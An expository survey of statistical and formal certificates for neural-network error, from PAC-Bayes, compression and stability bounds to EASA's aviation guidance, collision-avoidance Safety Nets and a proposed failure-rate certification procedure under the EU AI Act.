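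A Lipschitz constant turns this link into a guarantee. Suppose that no score changes by more than K when the input moves by one unit. If the input moves by a distance d, the leading score can fall by at most Kd and a rival can rise by at most Kd, so the lead shrinks by at most 2Kd. The label cannot change as long as

d < margin / (2K).

Khazem proves this and a version in which K needs to hold only in a neighbourhood of the input. The right-hand side is the certified radius. In the worked example, the product of the spectral norms gives K = 32, so an image with a margin of 1 has a certified radius of 1/64. For an image of length 1, that covers any disturbance up to about 1.6% of the image's length. The true distance to the nearest change of label may be much larger, because K is an overestimate.

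Such a certificate requires no i.i.d. assumption and no δ, since it follows from the weights and one image. In a safety case, it could support the claim that sensor noise below a given size will not change the classification of that image. The engineer would have to show that real disturbances stay below that size. This is hard for rain on the lens or a change of camera angle, which alter many pixels by large amounts.

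Khazem's theorem assumes that the image's true label is known. In use, only the predicted label is available, so the certificate may apply to a wrong prediction. More stability is therefore not always better. In Nagarajan and Kolter's sphere experiment, moving a point by 0.1 can change its correct label, and the network misclassified the moved points because its prediction stayed the same. A certified radius above 0.1 around a training point would have guaranteed that error.

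Training for wide margins does not by itself provide certificates either. Khazem's method penalises margins below 1 and predictions that change under mild noise or blur. On CIFAR-10, it raised one network's accuracy from 87.63% to 91.10%, and from 39.92% to 43.48% on artificially corrupted images. Khazem states that the method gives no certified robustness, because stable predictions under sampled noise do not bound K. In a safety case, the evidence for such a network would be its test results.

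Engineers can combine the two kinds of claim by running the certificate on a fresh test set. An image counts as a success only if the classifier labels it correctly and the margin and Lipschitz constant guarantee that the label stays the same within a large enough radius. If 9,000 of 10,000 images pass, the held-out bound at δ = 0.05 gives a success rate of at least 88.8% on future images from the same distribution.

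## Bounds tight enough to report: PAC-Bayes, compression and verified training

Some training-set bounds on error fall below 100% for real networks, and a few come within a percentage point of the measured error. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to networks with partly random weights, compression bounds to networks that fit in a very small file, and stability bounds to training procedures in which no single example has much influence. Like held-out bounds, all of these bounds assume i.i.d. data. They would be worth including in a safety case only if they supported a claim that a held-out test on the same data could not support equally well.

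### The PAC-Bayes bound

The union bound gets looser as the number of models that training could have picked grows. A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") instead gets looser the further training moves a probability distribution over networks. The analyst fixes one distribution, the prior P, before seeing the data, and training produces another, the posterior Q. A randomised network draws a new set of weights from Q for each image it classifies.

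With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every posterior Q satisfies

kl( R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n / δ) ) / n.

- R(Q) is the true error of the randomised network, averaged over its random weights as well as over inputs. R̂(Q) is the same average on the training examples.
- KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q/P) over networks drawn from Q. It is zero if training leaves the distribution unchanged, and it grows as Q concentrates on networks that were unlikely under P.
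- kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) is the same divergence for two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p. A computer searches for the largest R(Q) that satisfies the inequality, and that value is the bound, or certificate.

A looser version is easier to read:

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n / δ)) / 2n ).

This is almost the formula for choosing among M models, with KL in place of ln M. If P gives M models equal weight and Q puts all its weight on one of them, KL equals ln M.

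Random weights keep the divergence low. Suppose that P gives a weight a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with centre w₀ and variance λ, and Q gives it one with centre w and variance s. That weight then adds

½ ( s/λ − 1 − ln(s/λ) + (w − w₀)²/λ )

to KL. A weight that has neither moved nor narrowed adds nothing, whereas one that stays put but needs a variance a hundred times smaller adds about 1.8. The total is therefore small if most weights tolerate a lot of noise, which happens when training has found a wide region of almost equally good networks.

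### Certificates for handwritten digits

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, computed the first such bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. They divided the MNIST digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, and trained several networks on 55,000 images with standard methods. They then centred P on the random starting weights and Q on the trained weights, and minimised the bound. At each step, the algorithm added noise to the weights, measured the loss on the training images, added the complexity term, and adjusted the centres and variances to reduce the total. The number of mistakes does not change smoothly with the weights, so the algorithm used a smooth loss that is never smaller than that number. Finally, they drew 150,000 networks from Q to estimate its training error and allowed for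 the imprecision of that estimate.

The randomised version of a network with 471,000 parameters had a training error of 2.8% and a KL of 5,144, or about 0.01 per parameter. From these figures, the looser formula gives a bound of about 24% and the exact one gives 16.1%. The randomised network's test error was 3.4% and the original network's was 1.8%. When Dziugaite and Roy trained a network on random labels, the bound was 135%, which guarantees nothing, as it should for a network that was wrong on half of all new images. They acknowledge that the bounds are loose compared with the limits of around 3% obtained from held-out data.

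Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, narrowed the gap between certificate and test error on the full ten-class problem. They minimised a version of the bound that is tighter when errors are rare, and in some experiments they learned the prior from data. The theorem still holds as long as the prior, P, is independent of the examples used to compute the bound (*Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes*, 2021). To learn the prior, they trained an ordinary network on half of the 60,000 images and centred the prior on it. They then trained the posterior on all the images and computed the certificate from the half not used for the prior.

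| Source and network | Data used for the prior | Test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, 471,000 parameters, two-class MNIST | None | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Dziugaite and Roy, 2.4 million parameters, two-class MNIST | None | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, convolutional, MNIST | None | 5.13% | 21.65% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, fully connected, MNIST | Half | 2.02% | 2.79% |
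| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, convolutional, MNIST | Half | 1.04% | 1.55% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 15 layers, CIFAR-10 | 70% | 14.75% | 16.67% |

All the figures are for randomised networks. Without a learned prior, training for the certificate made the convolutional network much less accurate, with a test error of 5.13% against 0.92% for ordinary training. Minimising the bound had kept the weights close to their random starting values.

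### A learned prior and a held-out set

Nearly all the improvement came from the prior, and the final stage of training changed very little. The network at the centre of the convolutional prior already had a test error of 1.04%, the same as the final randomised network, and the KL term was about 0.0001 per example.

A simpler use of the same data is to treat the 30,000 images that played no part in training the prior as a held-out set for the network at the prior's centre. If that network also errs on 1.04% of them, an exact binomial bound at the same overall confidence (δ = 0.035) is about 1.15%, compared with the certificate of 1.55%. A union bound over 1,000 training settings would raise it to only about 1.3%. The same calculation for the CIFAR-10 network in the table gives about 15.4%, compared with 16.67%. The held-out bound is lower in both cases and covers an ordinary network with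 fixed weights.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues present their method as a way to learn from every example, and its final stage does sometimes reduce the test error. With a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a prior trained on half the data, one version of the method reduced it from 25.2% to 23.1%. But the certified error bound for the improved network was 37.3%, whereas a held-out bound for the prior network would have been about 25.7%. A safety case can rely only on the bound, so in this example the more accurate network would have the weaker case.

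*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) made a similar comparison by applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the prior network. It found that almost all the strength of existing bounds with learned priors came from the prior. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) describes the method as equivalent, on CIFAR-10, to a train–test split with added complexity.

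Sometimes the data must be split so that part of it can be used to choose the prior. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) analyses a problem with 100 training examples in which a common form of the bound is provably vacuous for every prior chosen without data. Using 24 of the examples to choose the prior lowers the bound to about 0.15.

### Compression bounds

A compression bound charges for the size of the file that stores the network. Suppose that a fixed program can rebuild the network exactly from a file of L bits. The analyst gives each possible file a share 2⁻ᴸ of the failure probability δ. If no valid file is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most δ, and the union bound gives

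R ≤ R̂ + √( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, keeping the square-root term to ten percentage points requires a file of at most about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes. With the 1.2 million images of ImageNet, the limit is about 4 kilobytes. An ordinary image network takes up megabytes, so researchers have to compress it severely.

In 2019, Zhou and colleagues used standard compression tools to obtain the first non-vacuous bound for an ImageNet network, a compact model called MobileNet. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) describes this bound, which covers only the compressed network. Lotfi and colleagues got tighter bounds by restricting training to a small random subspace of the possible weights, so that a few coarsely rounded numbers described the whole change from the initial weights.

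The same group then applied this idea to language models, which predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, covering models with up to about 800 million parameters. It treated each document as one example, which left few examples and required such heavy compression that the models wrote ungrammatical text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) treated each token as an example instead and gave bounds for models with as many as 70 billion parameters.

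Tokens in a text are not independent, so bounds of this kind use a theorem about sequences that compares each token's loss with its expected value given the preceding text. They therefore bound the average loss over the contexts that occurred in the training text, which is not the same as the loss on a new document.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) shows that the bound on the generalisation gap shrinks as models grow, provided they are trained with a fixed ratio of parameters to tokens. This happens because larger models' loss varies less from token to token and they need fewer bits per parameter. *Requential Coding* (2026) uses a code whose length grows more slowly than the number of parameters, which gives tighter bounds than even an idealised version of the earlier method, which stored each weight in four bits. These results help explain why large models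 generalise, but they concern next-token prediction, and a safety case would need the rate of a specific harmful mistake.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, bound such a rate for judges, which are language models that label another model's answers as safe or unsafe. They adapt an existing judge to new labelled examples by training very few numbers. Since the existing judge was fixed before anyone drew the new examples, only the adaptation counts towards the file size. For one judge with eight billion parameters, the smallest adaptation needs 64 bits for its weights and 16 bits for a shared scale.

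With only 792 training examples, that judge had a test error of 14.3% and a certificate of 38.2%. The best result on a dataset of 300,567 examples was a test error of 16.2% with a certificate of 16.9%. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, required files of 0.8 to 28 million bits on the larger dataset, and its bounds were vacuous. But its error rate was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower, so a developer who wants a certificate has to accept a somewhat worse judge.

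### Does the certificate cover the deployed model?

The certificates from Dziugaite and Roy and from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues hold only if the product draws new weights from Q for every input. Such a product could give two different answers to the same X-ray, which would complicate clinical use and accident investigation. A developer would normally deploy the network at the centre of Q instead, but the certificate does not limit that network's error. In the convolutional MNIST experiment, its error was 1.05%, almost the same as the randomised network's, but this was measured on the test set and is not guaranteed by the certificate.

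A weaker guarantee still holds for a majority vote over networks drawn from Q. The vote is wrong only when at least half of the networks are wrong, so its error is at most twice that of the randomised network. A certificate of 1.55% therefore becomes 3.1% for a vote over the whole of Q. Lamb and colleagues avoid the problem by certifying a single compressed judge with fixed weights, which can itself be deployed.

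Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, offer a way to certify an unmodified network. They train a simpler surrogate that has a tight certificate of its own, and measure how often the two models disagree on fresh examples. Whenever the target network is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree, so

true error of target ≤ true error of surrogate + probability of disagreement.

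Measuring disagreement does not require labels. If the surrogate's error is certified to be at most 5% and the models disagree on 100 of 10,000 unlabelled images, the disagreement rate is at most about 1.2%, so the target's error is at most about 6.2%. The probability that this combined bound fails is at most the sum of the two bounds' failure probabilities. Bazinet and colleagues applied the method to image and text classifiers, including ResNet18 and GPT2, and obtained much tighter bounds than earlier computable ones for unmodified networks.

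The method could suit a hospital with an archive of scans but few expert labels, provided the archive represents future patients. The surrogate still needs a good certificate. One option is a model that depends on only a few training examples, so that the rest serve almost as a test set. If 100 of 10,000 examples are enough to reproduce the model, the bound adds about 17 percentage points to allow for the choice of those 100.

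### Verifying the training run

A different approach measures how much the trained model depends on any one example. Suppose one network is trained on the original training set and another on a copy in which a fresh example z replaces one of the originals. Only the second network has seen z. Averaged over random draws of the data, the difference between their losses on z equals the average generalisation gap. This gap must therefore be small if swapping one example hardly changes the loss, a property called algorithmic stability. Earlier researchers proved stability from mathematical conditions on the loss function that deep networks rarely meet.

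Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, use formal verification to prove stability for an actual training run. They use abstract gradient training, which tracks an interval for every weight. At each step, the interval contains every value the weight could have if up to k training examples had been replaced with any others. For instance, a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 multiplied by an input of 2 gives between 1.8 and 2.2, and the program carries such intervals through every layer and update. After training, the same arithmetic gives an interval for the loss on any example. The width of that interval bounds how much up to k replacements could change the loss.

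The intervals describe training sets that resemble the one in hand, but the average gap depends on all possible training sets. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker therefore define a smoothed stability B. It is the worst stability of any training set, after a discount by a factor e^−β for each example in which that set differs from the observed one. Replacing one example changes ln B by at most β, so the observed value of B is unlikely to be far from typical. Their main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

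average gap ≤ B · exp( β √(n ln(1/δ) / 2) + nβ²/8 ).

With their default β of 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the exponential factor is about 3.9 for any n.

The networks in the experiments were small. After some tests on synthetic data, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker trained classifiers to separate odd from even digits, animals from vehicles in ImageNet photographs, and hateful from other posts on Twitter. Each classifier was trained on 500 examples and, in most runs, had a single hidden layer of 16 units or fewer. For photographs and posts, the classifier received features from a large, fixed pretrained network, so the verification covered only the small classifier and not the pretrained network.

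The bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than earlier ones with valid proofs, and comparable to numerical estimates that lacked them. On the synthetic data, one of those estimates repeatedly fell below the true gap. Computing the bounds for 100 values of k took two to four seconds. The bounds were looser for deeper networks because the intervals widen at each layer. Long training runs can also loosen them. The bounds limit the gap in cross-entropy, a training loss based on predicted probabilities, but a fault tree needs an error rate.

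The larger difficulty is that the theorem bounds the gap averaged over all the training sets developers might have drawn, while a safety case concerns the one model the manufacturer ships. An average gap of one percentage point could mean no gap on 95 training sets out of 100 and a gap of 20 points on the other five. The probability 1 − δ does not rule this out, because it is the probability that the bound on the average is correct.

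An appendix to the paper gives a bound for the single trained model, which Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker describe as considerably looser. For a deterministic training procedure, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ γ (1 + √(2n ln(1/δ))) + M √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Here M is the range of possible losses, and γ is the most that the loss on any one input could change if every training example were different. With 500 examples, δ = 0.05 and losses scaled so that M = 1, the first bracket is about 56 and the second term about 0.055. The bound then guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 only if γ is below about 0.0008. A model that meets this condition would give almost the same answers whatever data it had trained on, so it would have learned almost nothing. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker expect that sharper inequalities could tighten the result, and they agree that bounds for the observed training set may be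 more relevant in practice.

The method also does not currently reduce the need for test data. The experiments used 500 or 1,000 independent validation examples to estimate the average width of the loss intervals. With 1,000 fresh examples, Hoeffding's inequality alone bounds the shipped model's true error at no more than 3.9 percentage points above its measured error, at δ = 0.05.

### When labelled data are scarce

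The case for a training-set certificate is strongest when setting aside test examples would noticeably harm the model. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) compared PAC-Bayes certificates with held-out bounds on four datasets after removing part of the data, and found the certificates competitive, especially against the common Chernoff bound. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) found the same on small synthetic problems, but the exact binomial held-out bound still did better. The Chernoff bound is a looser form of the binomial bound, and standard PAC-Bayes proofs give at best the Chernoff bound when training leaves the prior unchanged.

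Lamb and colleagues varied the share of data they held out. On their two smallest datasets, with 792 and 1,344 examples, the PAC-Bayes certificate was up to 0.27 tighter than the held-out bound when the held-out share was very small. The held-out bound became tighter at around 10%. On a dataset of 28,984 examples, the held-out bound was already tighter at 1%.

Suppose a developer of the 792-example judge holds out 158 examples for testing and the judge gets 25 wrong. The exact held-out upper limit on its error rate at δ = 0.05 is about 21%, far below the certificate of 38.2%. The certificate would be preferable only if losing a fifth of the training data made the judge much worse.

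Medical data can be scarcer still, for example when each label requires a biopsy or a panel of specialists. Suppose a hospital has 200 labelled scans of a rare disease. If it reserves 50 and the model makes no mistakes on them, the true error is at most about 6%. If it uses all 200 to choose among M versions of an existing model, and the chosen version makes no mistakes, the limit on the true error is (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / n. This stays below 6% if M is at most about 8,000, or 13 bits. The hospital could therefore tune a decision threshold and a few settings on all its scans and still report the tighter limit. Retraining even one layer would usually take far more than 13 bits.

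So a certificate can be useful when a capable model already exists and needs only slight adjustment. The existing model must not have been trained on data from the patients used to compute the certificate, and the developer must deploy exactly the version that the certificate covers. The i.i.d. assumption also rules out using a collection of instructive cases from a teaching archive, or counting several scans of one patient separately towards n.

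Certificates can also help developers choose training settings. In more than 600 runs by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues on a tenth of MNIST, networks with lower certificates generally had lower test errors. Lamb and colleagues found that judges chosen by their certificates had an average test error of 21.7%, compared with 20.9% for judges chosen by their results on a 10% validation set. A developer with few labels could therefore accept slightly lower accuracy, do without a validation set, and keep all the reserved cases for a final held-out test.

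## The European aviation regulator's request for quantified bounds

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and their equipment, has made quantified generalisation bounds one of its objectives for learned components. It explored the idea with a start-up in 2020, added it to its guidance, commissioned tests of the available methods, and proposed a revision in June 2026. Engineers have since found that one kind of aviation system does not need a statistical bound.

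### From runway detection to learning assurance

For conventional aircraft software, engineers trace each piece of code to a requirement and check that the code fulfils it. They cannot do this for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training data and nobody wrote a requirement for each weight. Aviation Today (2021) quotes a draft in which EASA described the main challenge as guaranteeing that training on sampled data generalises to "unseen operational data". EASA proposed learning assurance, in which checks on the data and the training process largely replace checks on the code.

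The idea grew out of EASA's joint project with Daedalean, a Swiss company developing a camera system to find the runway and guide a landing. Their 2020 report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), drew on statistical learning theory for guarantees about performance on unseen data. It also introduced a W-shaped development process. In the usual V-shaped process, engineers work down from the whole system's requirements to its code, then back up through tests of larger and larger parts. The W adds a second V for the model. Developers prepare the data, plan the training, train the model and verify it before they turn it into software for the aircraft. EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021) developed learning assurance further.

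### Objective LM-04

EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist a human or work in a team with one. The paper is not binding, but EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects, so applicants have good reason to take its objectives seriously.

Objective LM-04 is one sentence long: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." EASA adds an "anticipated means of compliance", which describes how an applicant might do so. It asks for a tolerance ε on the generalisation gap G and a confidence parameter δ such that

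P(G < ε) > 1 − δ.

As an example, EASA gives a bound based on the VC dimension d of the model family and the number n of training examples:

G < √( (d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

With 10,000 training examples, a VC dimension of 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.55, which allows a gap of about 55 percentage points. Vapnik's standard version of this bound has an extra d inside the root and ln(4/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), which raises the result to about 0.63. An applicant should therefore use a published theorem rather than the formula in the concept paper.

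Large networks need far more data. For a VC dimension of one million, EASA's formula requires about 124 billion training examples to bring the gap below one percentage point. Citing the 2020 report, EASA describes the bounds for large models as "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data". It does not rule out sharper bounds, but for now it points applicants to bounds computed on held-out data in the testing phase.

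The only drawback of a held-out bound that EASA mentions is that the applicant needs a large test set as well as a training set, but other objectives already require a test set. Under LM-09, the applicant must measure the trained model's performance on test data and pass the result to the safety assessment. For safety-related applications, the test set must not share any data points with the training or validation data. An applicant who has met these requirements only has to choose δ and apply the formula for a held-out bound. LM-09 also supplies the figure for a fault tree, because a limit on the generalisation gap is of little use for assessing safety until someone adds the training error to it.

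Several of EASA's other conditions protect the validity of a held-out bound. If developers change the data or the training settings because of poor test results, EASA warns that the test set may no longer be valid and that they may need a new one. This prevents a team from repeating the same test until it gets a lucky result. EASA also does not currently accept models that keep learning in service, which a bound for a fixed model would not cover.

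EASA advises that the test set should ideally consist of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for instance at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. However, the applicant should compute a separate bound for the synthetic cases, as with Kaindl and Kramer's edge cases.

Issue 02 is also circular if the applicant uses the held-out bound that EASA recommends in the meantime. LM-04 is part of the preparation for training, and under a later objective, LM-14, the applicant should verify the anticipated bounds on the test set. A held-out bound would then be checked against the same data that produced it. The check makes sense for a training-set bound, but it is weak because almost any model will pass a bound that allows a gap of 55 points.

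### What the MLEAP project found

EASA expected to refine its advice on LM-04 with results from MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), a two-year research project that ended in May 2024. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP*, describe its three test cases:

- A speech recogniser transcribes air traffic controllers' instructions to pilots. The target was a word error rate of 10%, whatever the noise, speed of speech or accent.
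- An inspection system looks for dents and lightning damage on aircraft in service. The target was 95% accuracy.
- A network replaces the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The target was to reproduce the tables completely.

The team updated a classification of bound methods begun in the 2020 report. The *MLEAP final deliverable* (2024) reports precise bounds for moderately sized networks but inconclusive results for deep ones, so EASA's concession about large models still stands. Galibert and colleagues also list misunderstood bounds among the common mistakes in machine learning projects, and warn that some norm-based measures correlate negatively with generalisation, as Jiang and colleagues had found.

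A held-out bound could support the first two targets with existing theory. At δ = 0.05, the inspection system would have to classify about 60 independent images without error to support a claim of 95% accuracy, or roughly 1,400 if it got 4% of them wrong. In the speech task, all the words from one controller share an accent and a microphone, so the number of speakers and recordings matters more than the number of words.

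MLEAP's findings on data are more troubling for a safety case. The team looked for ways to check that a dataset is complete and represents the conditions of use, and identified more than fifteen factors that influence these two properties. None of the tools it tested could isolate any of these factors, and all gave fuzzy results that an expert had to interpret. Even a bound computed on held-out data depends on that data being representative, and the team found no tool that could establish this by itself.

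### The 2026 revision and the proposed rule

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit knowledge), and advanced automation that does not require a human to be present.

It also splits LM-04 in two, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). Applicants are asked for a bound before training under objective S-LM-06, and for evidence of generalisation afterwards under SU-LM-14, which also absorbs the old LM-14. The split removes the circularity, because an applicant can now present a bound computed from held-out data as evidence after training without pretending to have predicted it.

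It is less clear how anyone with a large network could meet S-LM-06. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center judge that the bounds from learning theory are still too loose. One candidate is the allowance that a held-out bound adds to the measured error. It depends only on the number of test cases and δ, so a developer can promise before training starts that a test on 10,000 cases will put the true error at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error, at δ = 0.05. But this promise concerns the precision of the test and would hold equally for a useless network. If EASA wants a prediction of the network's performance, only a training-set bound or a special design could provide it.

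The initial S and U in the new codes appear to stand for supervised and unsupervised learning. If so, a bound would be required in advance only for supervised learning, where the training examples have labels. That would be consistent with Issue 02, where EASA expected LM-04 to be harder to meet with unsupervised learning and therefore limited unsupervised methods to components of low criticality.

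As of September 2026, EASA's request for generalisation bounds was still guidance, and binding rules were in preparation. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it presents as a response to the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation, with a second proposal due in 2026. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described the notice as a proposal and reported no adoption. That month, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that the agency was moving towards domain-specific requirements.

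### Checking every entry in a collision-avoidance table

MLEAP's third test case differs from the other two because a table already gives the correct answer for every input it contains. It concerns the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems, which warn a pilot or a drone of an approaching aircraft and advise a manoeuvre. Their designers calculate a score in advance for every possible advisory in every situation on a grid, and the aircraft follows the advisory with the highest score. The tables take up hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily reduced version needs about 4 gibibytes, but a current flight management computer has about 512 megabytes of memory.

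Engineers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the tables in less space. These networks make some mistakes, and a wrong advisory could steer one aircraft towards the other. Christensen and colleagues remove the mistakes with a design called a Safety Net, which they built for two simplified, open-source versions of the system.

The horizontal version advises turns. It has 40 grids, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to closest approach, and each grid has its own small network. Each grid covers 32 distances to the other aircraft, 41 bearings and 41 relative headings, which makes 53,792 points. The vertical version advises climbs and descents, and has nine grids of 4,053,465 points each. Christensen and colleagues trained each network on every point of its grid and then ran it on the same points. Wherever its advisory differed from the original table's, they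 stored the point and the correct advisory in a list of exceptions. In flight, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point, checks the list for that point, and uses the network only if the point is not there.

| | Horizontal version | Vertical version |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
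| Memory for the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

A mebibyte (MiB) is about 1.05 million bytes. On an ordinary processor, the horizontal version produced an advisory in about 20 microseconds and the vertical version in about 46. The real system has to produce only one advisory a second.

The networks alone would give a wrong advisory at about 7,500 points in the horizontal version and 810,000 in the vertical one. Adding the exceptions reduces the error over the grid to zero. This claim needs no δ, because nobody drew a sample, and no i.i.d. assumption, because it holds for every grid point however often each situation occurs. Distribution shift cannot invalidate it as long as the aircraft stays within the range of the grid. The developers also need no separate test set, and overfitting does no harm, because the training data include every grid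 point.

Christensen and colleagues argue that the exhaustive check satisfies SU-LM-14, the objective for evidence after training. It arguably satisfies S-LM-06 as well, because the developers know before training that the final error on the grid will be zero. Any network becomes error-free there once the list contains all its mistakes, and a worse network just needs a longer list.

Comparison with the 4 GiB table overstates the memory savings, because that table covers a fuller version of the problem. A Safety Net returns only an advisory for the nearest grid point, so a plain table with one byte per grid point would give the same answers in less memory, about 2.1 MiB for the horizontal version and 35 MiB for the vertical one. The vertical version's list of exceptions is large because each entry takes up about 280 bytes. Christensen and colleagues estimate that 17-byte entries would reduce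 the whole vertical system to about 20 MiB. The networks should be more useful on the full-sized problem, where a single horizontal grid would have around 1.2 billion points and even one byte per point would exceed the flight computer's memory. Nobody yet knows how many exceptions such a grid would produce.

The guarantee also covers only the grid points. Between them, the original tables interpolate, whereas a Safety Net rounds to the nearest point, so the two can give different advice. If the 41 bearings are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can shift the other aircraft's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 30,000 feet, that is a sideways displacement of about 2,400 feet. An earlier Safety Net used formal verification to prove agreement over whole boxes between the grid points, but only for a single time to closest approach and fixed aircraft speeds. Christensen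 and colleagues leave such proofs for their design to future work. A safety case would need separate evidence that the original table gives good advice and that the sensors report the situation correctly.

The method does not work for camera images. There are about 10²³⁶ (2⁷⁸⁴) possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, a resolution far too coarse for a landing system, so no computer could check them all. There is also no table of correct answers, because a person has to look at each image to decide whether it shows a runway. Checking a manageable selection and rounding each new image to the nearest one would not help either. Neighbouring grid points in collision avoidance describe similar encounters, but two photographs of a runway can differ in only a few pixels when one shows a distant aircraft on it, and in nearly every pixel when only the light has changed. The developers of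 Daedalean's runway detector would still need a sample of images and a statistical bound.

### A proposal to certify failure rates under AI law

EASA can ask for a bound without naming a limit, because an aircraft's safety assessment already determines how often each component may fail. Most other fields that use AI have no such limits. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, point out that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust but does not specify an acceptable failure rate or how to measure it. They propose a certification procedure modelled on aviation.

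In the first stage, before any testing, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that the system must withstand, such as glare or sensor noise. Levy and Perl write δ for the acceptable failure probability. This δ is unrelated to the δ of a generalisation bound.

In the second stage, the developer measures the failure rate with two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA starts from one image that the model classifies correctly and generates many randomly disturbed copies. For each copy, it records the highest score the model gives any wrong class. It then tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution, transforming them first if necessary. From the fitted curve, it calculates how often a disturbance would push the score over a failure threshold. The second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of images from one category, such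 as pedestrians. It averages the results and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality. The system passes if the total does not exceed the authority's limit.

RoMA needs only the model's scores, not its weights, so an outside body could repeat the procedure on a commercial product. Its estimates were good where researchers could check them. On collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, it took under 16 minutes and came within 1% of the exact failure probability, which took hours to compute. For a language model that read text with typing errors, its estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the true value, even though the scores did not follow a normal distribution.

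Accuracy of this order is useful if the acceptable failure rate is several per cent, but Levy and Perl's main example is an emergency braking system with a limit of one failure per billion operating hours. They divide this allowance among glare, scratches on the lens and thermal noise in the sensor, and weight each by how often it occurs:

Σ (exposure to disturbance i) × P(failure under disturbance i) ≤ 10⁻⁹.

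Levy and Perl did not test a real braking system, and testing one against this limit would be infeasible. Even if no disturbance ever changed an answer, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality would fall to 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence only after about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take some 73 million years to test at a thousand images per second. Levy and Perl note that developers can calculate the required sample size in advance, but they do not give the figure for their example. The formula also mixes units, since the limit is per hour and the tools measure failures per disturbed image.

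RoMA can estimate rare failures from few samples because it assumes a normal distribution, which is also its weakest assumption at such low rates. A probability of one in a billion corresponds to six standard deviations above the mean. The largest of a thousand samples is usually only a little beyond three, so a test on those samples cannot show whether the curve is accurate at six. Hoeffding's inequality does not correct for this, because it accounts only for the random choice of images, not for errors in the probability calculated for each image.

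If the scores clearly fail the normality test, Levy and Perl suggest either checking every case, which is feasible only for very small problems, or narrowing the range of disturbances until the scores pass. Narrowing the range is risky, since a developer who drops a type of glare because it produces irregular scores may be dropping the condition under which the brakes are most likely to fail. Levy and Perl want the certificate to mark such conditions as uncertified, and the system would then need a way to recognise them on the road.

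gRoMA tests only images that the model classifies correctly, so its result is not the true error. A detector that missed one pedestrian in twenty in undisturbed images could still receive a certificate if its correct answers were stable. To bound the error under disturbance, a developer would have to add the failure rate from gRoMA to a bound on the error in undisturbed images, calculated from held-out data. Levy and Perl accept that the certificate lapses if operating conditions change materially.

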